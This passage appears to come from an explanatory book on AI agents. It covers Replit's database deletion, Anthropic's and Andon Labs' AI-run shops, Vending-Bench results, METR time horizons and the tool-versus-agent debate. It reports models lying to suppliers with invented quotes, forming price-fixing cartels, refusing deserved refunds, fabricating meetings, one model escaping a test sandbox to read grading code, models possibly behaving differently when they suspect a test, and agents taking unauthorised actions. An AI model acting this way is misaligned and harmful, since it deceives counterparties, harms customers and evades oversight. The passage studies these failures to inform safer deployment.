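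An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, but it does not make the action impossible. The instruction is part of the text that the model receives, along with the user's other messages, the code and any error reports. The model usually follows it. Suppose that an agent breaks an instruction once in 1,000 opportunities and has 2,000 opportunities in a year. If each is independent, the chance of at least one violation is

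1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%

An administrator can also restrict the agent through the database, by giving it an account that can only read data. If the model then writes a command to delete a table, the database rejects it. This restriction works even if the model misinterprets its instructions or fails to follow them.

Replit's response included this kind of restriction. According to Tom's Hardware, the company began automatically separating the development database from the live one, so that the agent could experiment on a copy. It also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a "planning-only" mode, in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking the live program. That mode would be A2 in ExxonMobil's terms.

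Some other controls would probably not have prevented the deletion. ExxonMobil's agent carries the identity of the employee who made the request, which should stop it from doing anything the employee may not do, but Lemkin presumably had the right to delete his own database. He wouldn't have learned of the risk from the product's assigned level either. The month before, Feng and colleagues had listed Replit Agent at level 3, where the agent consults its user, but this level described how the product normally worked with people, not which databases it could reach.

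Technical restrictions can also fail. While Tomitsuka and colleagues were developing their benchmark, one model got out of a poorly isolated test environment and read the code that graded the answers. The researchers ran the final tests in better isolated environments with no internet access. A read-only account also doesn't prevent wrong answers. The lamp shop's model needed only read access to mislead the manager about the discount.

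### The four questions

A data agent can be given a wide range of tasks, because its users can ask about anything in the company's records and the model can write a new program for each question. But its ability is uneven. The best overall model on the newest benchmark scored 90 on finance tasks and 35 on forecasting, so a manager who has seen it do well on finance may trust it too much on forecasting.

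A language model's permissions determine whether it advises or acts. With read-only access, it answers questions and leaves the business decision to a person. With write access to a live database or an online shop, the same model can change records or prices.

The person who asked the question usually checks the answer, but often sees only the report. To find the missing northern orders, the manager would have to see the query or compare the result with a separate total. Requiring approval before each change to a database protects against a different kind of mistake, but works only if the approver can tell from the command what it will do.

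A firm can correct a wrong report once someone spots the error, although it may already have acted on the report. It can recover deleted data if it has a recent backup that the agent can't reach. Silent corruption may be the hardest to fix. People notice a deleted table the same day, but a badly repaired one may put wrong figures into reports for months, and by then the backups may contain the same errors.

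## Language models that run a shop

A firm can expand a model's permissions one at a time, as the lamp shop could with its data agent. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems, instead let a model make most of the decisions in a small business all at once, gave it money and told it to make a profit.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. Its instructions said that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to generate profits by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. An order went roughly like this:

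1. An Anthropic employee asked for a product on Slack, the company's messaging service.
2. Claudius searched the web for suppliers and emailed a wholesaler.
3. Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the model, supplied the goods. Its staff also stocked the fridge for an hourly fee.
4. Claudius set the price on the checkout and saved important figures in its notes.

The shop's full history was too long for the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once, so the model used the notes as its memory. It recorded balances and expected cash flow and looked them up later.

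The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of tungsten cubes, which an employee had first requested as a joke, and priced them below cost. Claudius also missed easy profits. For example, when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost about $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

Claudius gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. With the discount, a snack bought for $2.40 and priced at $3.00 would sell for $2.25, turning a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

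It also invented facts. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It reported a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and later said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team, then wrote notes about a meeting with them that never happened. Anthropic does not know what caused this episode.

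### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, *Project Vend*, reports that the shop did much better with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

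Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions at around the same time, and employees were also getting tired of asking for discounts, so it is unclear how much each change helped.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions, but it worked poorly. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic noted that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. A second copy of a model is therefore a weak substitute for a human check.

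An employee asked Claudius to agree now on a price for onions to be bought in January. Claudius and a second agent planned a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which one side would pay the other the difference if the market price changed. Neither agent raised a problem until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and they then cancelled the plan.

Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* says that the newsroom's shop started with $1,000 and was ruined by orders including a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Even the improved office shops needed people to deliver goods, fill shelves and get the agents out of awkward deals. Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to pay suppliers directly, so a person had to approve every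 purchase.

### The simulated shop

Tests in a real shop are slow and hard to repeat, so Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, built the first version to measure whether a model stays coherent over a long period. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), they reported that performance often deteriorated as a run went on, even though each task was very simple.

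In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the benchmark, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year, paying $2 a day for its location. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and restock the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds.

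The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs. The instructions tell the model that its primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance, and that it will be "judged solely" on that balance. Futurism's headline describes this as profit "at all costs", which is stronger than the wording of the instructions.

The table lists results for six models and the behaviour Andon Labs found in the models' emails, notes and reasoning. Most of it comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

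| Model | Average final balance | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes and took part in price-fixing |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |
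| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices that matched reality |

The best score is only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The balance excludes the cost of running the model, which was $810 a year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs narrows the gap between the two models' balances from $1,087 to $381.

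A newer model doesn't always earn more. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth in November 2026, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on vending operations at several sites, notes that the final outcome shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A low balance could come from poor haggling, unsold stock or generous refunds that might please customers.

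### Lies and price-fixing

Language models often misremember figures, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. That supplier matched the false quote, which saves $350 on every 1,000 cans. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices.

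Customers also missed out on refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six games in Vending-Bench Arena, a version where several models run competing machines at the same location. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 ignored complaints that deserved a refund, while the earlier Opus 4.6 had falsely promised refunds.

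Models also fixed prices in the Arena. Opus 4.6 persuaded three rival models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games, and broke 11 of those agreements.

A model whose only goal is to increase its balance might do both. Suppose, for example, that two machines buy water for $1 a bottle and share their customers equally.

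| Prices | Bottles sold per week | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2 | 50 each | $50 each |
| Both agree on $3 | 40 each | $80 each |
| One secretly charges $2.75, the other $3 | 85 and 0 | $148.75 and $0 |

The agreement raises both parties' profits at customers' expense, and the party that breaks it profits even more. The 11 broken truces show that Opus 5 was an unreliable partner, but the harm to customers came from the agreements, since breaking them benefits customers.

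This behaviour varied between models and did not increase with every release. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8 and less price-fixing than by earlier models, although it also made less money. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 lied to suppliers, as earlier models had, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

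### Real shops in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, games and gifts. Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, manages the shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage.

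Luna chose the stock, designed the logo and hired the staff. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), the founders signed the lease, helped with permits and formally employ the staff through Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes the agent as handling prices, orders and work schedules mostly without human input, and consulting a human "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. Like the Replit agent's explanation, this account needs checking against logs.

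Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day and ordered too many kinds of scented candle. The shop had lost about $13,000 by April, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent takes about half of that. An SFGate reporter who visited in September found no customers, and the shop was still losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

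In August, news outlets reported that Luna had fired an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a lateness policy but forgotten it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna was therefore closer to a tool in that decision than the headlines suggested.

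Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where Google's Gemini lost $6,000 before Andon replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

### Incompetence and harmful pursuit of profit

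Some of these failures are incompetence, in which the model acts against its own goal, as when Claudius sold cubes below cost or sent customers to a false account. Others are harmful pursuit of the goal, in which the model gains money at somebody else's expense, as with the false soda quote, which worked as intended.

The difference can be hard to see from the outside because the onion contract and the price-fixing agreements would both break US law. The agents in the onion case did not know the law, and dropped the plan once somebody told them about it. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it, but later moved toward similar agreements anyway. More information fixes the first kind of failure but may not help with the second.

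A model that does better on a profit test should make fewer incompetent mistakes, because most of them lower the balance. A false quote or a refused refund raises the balance unless somebody catches and punishes it. A developer who improves a model based only on its profits will therefore remove incompetence but may leave false quotes and refused refunds in place, or even encourage them, much as rewarding persuasion can encourage false sales claims.

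Some misconduct also requires skill. In the first phase, Claudius often set an item's price without checking what the item cost. To produce its list of false prices, Opus 5.5 had to find the real ones, reduce each by about a fifth and present the lower figures as a believable history. A less capable model might have made up a figure that no supplier would take seriously.

However, a more skilled model is not necessarily less honest. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance in Andon Labs' September results and never lied, while GPT-6 Sol earned slightly less and lied. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Six models are too few to establish a general relationship, but they do show that a firm cannot judge an agent's honesty from its profits.

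### How much a staged shop can show

A sceptic can fairly object that none of these was an ordinary business. Anthropic's employees were trying to trick Claudius for fun. Barmann (2026) argues in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Andon Market has no clear purpose except to advertise Andon Labs. Andon Labs' founders told Observer they use the shop to find out what AI can and cannot handle. Both could be true, and a company that tests AI benefits when its tests make news.

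Another weakness of the simulation is that a model may realise it is being tested. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper, such as that each product has a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's collapse as a trap and complaints as test questions. It also placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicion of the test may therefore partly explain its low rank.

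A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also affect its honesty. It might lie more freely to a supplier it believes is imaginary, as a poker player bluffs without being a dishonest person. Or it might behave better because it expects its conduct to be graded. According to TechFeed's summary, Petersson responds to the first possibility by saying that nobody has established that models can distinguish a test from real operations as reliably as people distinguish a video game from life. This is a good reason not to dismiss the results, but it does not establish how often a model would lie to a firm's real suppliers.

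The objection weakens the evidence that the models pursue profit harmfully more than the evidence that they are incompetent. Real shops have lost money through forgotten schedules, bad prices and careless orders, while most of the reported lies and all of the price-fixing come from simulations. The clearest case from a real shop is milder than these. Luna did not tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that saying so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. When one candidate remarked that the camera was off, Luna did say that it was an AI and had no face, bzh.life reports.

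According to ZenML, Andon Labs has developed a compromise: it copies a real shop's situation into a simulation. Researchers can then run the same day many times without harming anyone, and the model has fewer clues that it is in a test.

Few firms will soon let a model run an entire shop, but a firm might well let an agent negotiate with suppliers and judge it by the prices it gets. Although that job is much smaller than Luna's, it gives the agent the same incentive that led several models to invent quotes.

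### The four questions

Luna has the widest range of tasks so far. It sets prices, buys stock, interviews applicants and answers customers, and its failures have involved anything from candles to employment policy.

All these agents act, but their permissions differ. Claudius could set a price alone but needed a person to pay a supplier. Luna has a credit card and can buy inventory itself, but people at Andon Labs carry out any dismissals. In the simulation, the model makes every decision for a year.

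Customers, employees and the operators all check the real shops, mostly after something has gone wrong. The onion contract failed only because somebody in the conversation knew an obscure law. A supplier who receives a false quote usually cannot check it, and the shop's owner may see only a good price. The owner would have to compare the agent's emails with its invoices to catch the lie.

The owner's financial losses are limited by the money the agent can spend, and a person can stop the agent. Harm to others may not show up in the accounts, or may show up as profit. A shop can pay a refund late, but it would struggle to find everyone it overcharged for a bottle of water. A job candidate who accepted an offer without knowing that the manager was an AI can resign, but may already have given up another job.

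## How generality and independence are measured

The final balance of a simulated shop measures how well one model does one job. Measuring how far AI in general has moved toward autonomous systems requires methods that apply to many models and many kinds of work. Some researchers sort systems into levels, and others test how hard a task a model can finish. AI companies can also count what their customers' agents do. These methods can give very different impressions of the same model.

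### The Levels of AGI grid

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and replaced the single threshold with a grid. The rows describe performance compared with people, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones.

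| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based software | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
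| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Advertising software that sets bids belongs in the narrow column, but its row depends on how it is compared with people. Nobody could price an advertising slot while a web page loads, so the software is superhuman in speed. It may or may not set better bids than a skilled buyer with plenty of time. If a shop's website reported every sale twice, the software would set worse bids than anyone who had noticed the error.

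A language model belongs in the general column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that systems from about 2024 reached only the Emerging level on this grid. Today's models are much better, but they are hard to place because Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks a general system must master or what share of them it must pass.

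Suppose a model reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on six tasks out of ten and the 20th percentile on the other four. The model is rated Expert if six tasks out of ten are enough to qualify for a level, but only Emerging if nine are required. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high, which favours the lower rating. Models in late 2026 are similarly uneven, so a claim that one has or hasn't reached a given level means little without the list of tasks used to test it.

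Morris and colleagues graded autonomy separately, on six levels from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent". These levels, like the levels of user involvement that Feng and colleagues later proposed, describe how people and software divide the work. A designer may choose a lower level than the model could handle. Morris and colleagues also described the capability that would make each level likely to succeed. Full autonomy, for example, would probably require a general system with Virtuoso-level performance or better.

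The bidding software fits the second-highest autonomy level, where the AI drives the work and a person gives guidance. It can't reach the top level, because Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous system can identify when to consult people, which the software can't do. The top of their scale therefore describes how well a system could work independently, but a firm can let software run independently even if it does so badly. For example, Andon Labs let Luna run a shop long before anyone had shown that a model could run one at a profit.

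The grid also links levels to risks. Morris and colleagues expected the most extreme risks mainly at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels of general AI, but listed targeted manipulation much lower, where the AI is only a consultant. The experiments with chatbots that sell books support placing manipulation at that lower level.

### Five dimensions of an agent

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys how researchers evaluate agents and groups their methods under five dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to the bidding software and to Claudius, the model that ran Anthropic's office shop in 2025.

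| Dimension | Bidding software | Claudius |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction: perceiving and changing its surroundings | Reads signals about a search and changes only bids | Searched the web, emailed suppliers and set prices |
| Learning and adaptation: improving and modifying its behaviour | Updates its model as results come in | Kept notes, but offered discounts again days after agreeing to stop |
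| Autonomy: working without outside guidance | Sets every bid alone | Set prices alone, but needed a person to pay suppliers |
| Goal-directed behaviour: forming, understanding and achieving objectives | Pursues a target that the advertiser chose | Was told to make a profit, but passed up about $85 on a case of soft drinks |
| Temporal coherence: staying consistent across memory, context and intent | Has no conversation to remember | Invented a colleague and a meeting |

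The narrow system rates higher on learning and autonomy, although most people would call Claudius the agent. Adding the five dimensions into one "agenticness" score would hide this. It would also leave out generality, which is not one of the five.

Industry definitions classify the same two systems differently. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's description of agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for their users, which would include the bidding software. Anthropic's description requires a language model that directs its own process, which would exclude the software.

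The survey's Tool Dexterity Index gives an agent 1 point each time it uses a tool well, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that has ten opportunities, uses a tool well in seven, misuses one in one and ignores a better one in two scores (7 − 1 − 1) / 10 = 0.5. A badly worded search and a deleted database both count as −1, so the index measures skill but is of little use to a firm assessing risk.

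### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff estimate it:

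1. They pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
2. They run the model about six times on each task. A program scores the results, and people check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. They fit a logistic curve, like the one in the churn model, that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
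4. They read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%. They also report the point where it crosses 80%.

One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points give a k of about 0.58 and determine the rest of the curve.

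| Length of task for a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The curve is quite flat, so the model fails at some tasks well under "nearly five hours" and succeeds at some well over it. The figure doesn't mean the model can be left to work alone for that long. A manager who wanted four successes out of five could give it only half an hour's work. If the formula held up to 99% reliability, the horizon would be about seven seconds. It probably doesn't hold that far, and METR says that measuring the 99% point would require many more very short tasks.

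The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm might therefore find a group of tasks on which a model is dependable, but only by testing the model on the firm's own tasks.

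### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Kwa and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its chart in April 2025. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by February 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that are too hard for it, but Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the collection.

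When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus gives the model's horizon as 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives its horizon at 80% reliability as about 4 hours.

METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones for the results it published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a week means 40 hours, that is more than 20 times the figure for o3. But METR estimated the human times for the added tasks, so the newest figures may depend more on judgment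 than the early ones.

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check. This is difficult when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good, as is the case with most marketing plans.

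### How quickly the horizon is growing

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on a later update, puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for recent models. Poleg, who charts METR's data, gives a doubling time of about 188 days across all years and about 129 days since 2023. Faisal's account of the November results gives 3.6 months.

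These estimates differ mainly in which models they include, but that choice greatly affects forecasts. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours in two years if it doubled every seven months, and to about 100 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. The recent estimates all show faster growth since 2023 or 2024, but they are based on fewer models, and the latest of those are the hardest to measure. In April 2026 Lee could not tell whether the newest speed-up was real or a statistical accident.

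Equal multiples of time may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons could have risen quickly from 2 to 30 minutes without any sudden improvement in ability.

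### Test tasks and real work

Critics mostly accept that models have improved at METR's tasks but doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks have a penalty for mistakes or limits on resources. He also considers the group that provided the human completion times too small and unrepresentative. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliable performance, and that the tasks cover only software.

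METR agrees with much of this. It describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, and compares the human times to those of a new employee or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project. In its follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it; a program can pass every check and still be hard to maintain.

Internal figures from AI companies suggest that the difference is large. According to Naam, models reached 80% success on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. In his comparison, the horizons predicted from the models' scores on a general capability index were 41 and 33 times as long. The comparison has weaknesses, since METR did not measure the predicted horizons and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools.

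Length is also measured differently for the two kinds of task. An expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, so the same work can count as 16 minutes in one dataset and more than two and a half hours in the other. If that accounts for a factor of ten, the horizon on real work would still be about a third or a quarter of the prediction. Either way, a published horizon isn't a reliable measure of how long a job a firm can hand over to AI.

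### What people let agents do

METR measures what a model can do when nobody interrupts it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much independence customers give the company's models. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 *tool calls*, which are a model's requests for other software to do something, such as search a database or send a message. They used Claude to classify each call because privacy rules prevented them from reading the data themselves. They also studied whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

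A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. At least a quarter of the calls therefore had no apparent human involvement, although a person may have reviewed some of the results later without Anthropic being able to observe it.

Programming dominated. The software company Cosmic JS, summarising the study, gives these shares of tool calls:

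| Kind of work | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 49.7% |
| Back-office automation | 9.1% |
| Marketing and copywriting | 4.4% |
| Sales and customer records | 4.3% |
| Finance and accounting | 4.0% |
| Data analysis | 3.5% |

Marketing, sales and data analysis together make up 12.2% of tool calls, whereas 52% of American firms that use AI told the Census Bureau that they use it in sales and marketing. The figures are compatible because the survey counts a firm once however little it uses AI, and an employee who asks a chatbot for a slogan may not trigger any tool call.

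Counting calls also overstates the share of work that takes many steps. If one agent makes 99 calls to repair a program and another makes one call to answer a customer, programming is half of the jobs but 99% of the calls. Marketing's share of agents' jobs could therefore be higher than 4.4%. Other evidence still points to software as the main use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 published tools for agents and found that 67% were for software and IT. Tools for finance and business management made up 18%, but the servers that host them had only about 5% of downloads.

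In Claude Code, half of all stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds before the model finished, asked a question or the user stopped it. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product mattered as well as the model.

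Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Comparing 45 minutes with METR's nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 can't establish this, as the researchers caution, because the first figure measures elapsed time and METR's measures task difficulty. The conclusion may still be true, but Anthropic has an interest in it because it sells the agents.

### Why neither kind of evidence is enough

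Test scores don't determine how autonomous a system is in use. A firm may give a high-scoring model few permissions, while the bidding software acts without approval even though it would fail all of METR's tasks.

Wide permissions don't guarantee independent behaviour. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, unrestricted control of their own virtual computers and a timer that could prompt them to work every half hour. People still initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. Faults in the timer may explain part of this.

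Usage data describe the permissions users gave in the past, which they can change in seconds. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. An average from early 2026 may therefore understate the autonomy that the same people allow a year later. It is also weak evidence of what a model could do with permissions that nobody has yet given it.

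Rare events are also hard to see in averages. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions on real systems outside the companies. A few such actions would barely change the percentages in a sample of a million tool calls, and a test that scores only task completion might count them as successes.

The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent nearly three months at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI. Yet employees told them that research there still advanced mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous work. Neither test scores nor a count of autonomous projects would have revealed both facts.

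### The four questions

Generality is the hardest of the four to measure. METR's main figures cover three technical fields, and METR expects time horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously. A good result in programming is therefore weak evidence that a model can plan a marketing campaign.

Counts of tool calls only partly show whether a system advises or acts, because looking up a customer's record and changing it are both tool calls. A firm would learn more by counting the calls that change something outside the conversation.

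Anthropic found that people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex, where mistakes may be harder to spot. Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer steps in advance but interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be supervising differently, although interrupting the agent can't undo an action such as sending an email.

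Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Checking only the final result can also miss failures. In ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks with emails, calendars and bills, about 10% of the attempts that generally produced the right result still broke at least one safety requirement, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. An owner who approved each payment could catch such an error if they compared the payment with the original bill.

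## The proposal to keep AI as a tool

Some researchers want very capable AI to give advice while people make the decisions, an idea about a decade older than today's language models. People could then stop a mistake before it takes effect, just as an owner who approves each payment can stop a wrong one before any money moves.

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute hoped to make superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals, a project it called "Friendly AI". Karnofsky objected that the institute had overlooked the simpler option of building AI that has no goals and takes no actions.

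### Karnofsky's argument

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of the critique. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the software has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky thought artificial general intelligence could work the same way. Programmers would write the part that scores the options but not the part that carries out a choice. This is the two-step distinction between tools and agents used here.

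He believed such a system was possible, though he wasn't highly confident that intelligence always involves scoring options as a separate step. He also thought it should be people's default picture of advanced AI, because nearly all existing software could run as a tool. He recommended that researchers take the option seriously before trying to build a friendly agent.

Karnofsky had already heard three objections:

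- A system that rewrites its own program might have to be an agent. He replied that developers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and would then have a better tool.
- A tool might have to act in order to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and tell people what else to collect. They could drop some of their checks once the process had proved reliable.
- Somebody might build an agent anyway to gain power. He replied that security measures would help more than a theory of friendly AI, which such a reckless person would probably ignore.

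The second reply is that a tool can gradually become an agent. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, let it run without approvals about twice as often as new users.

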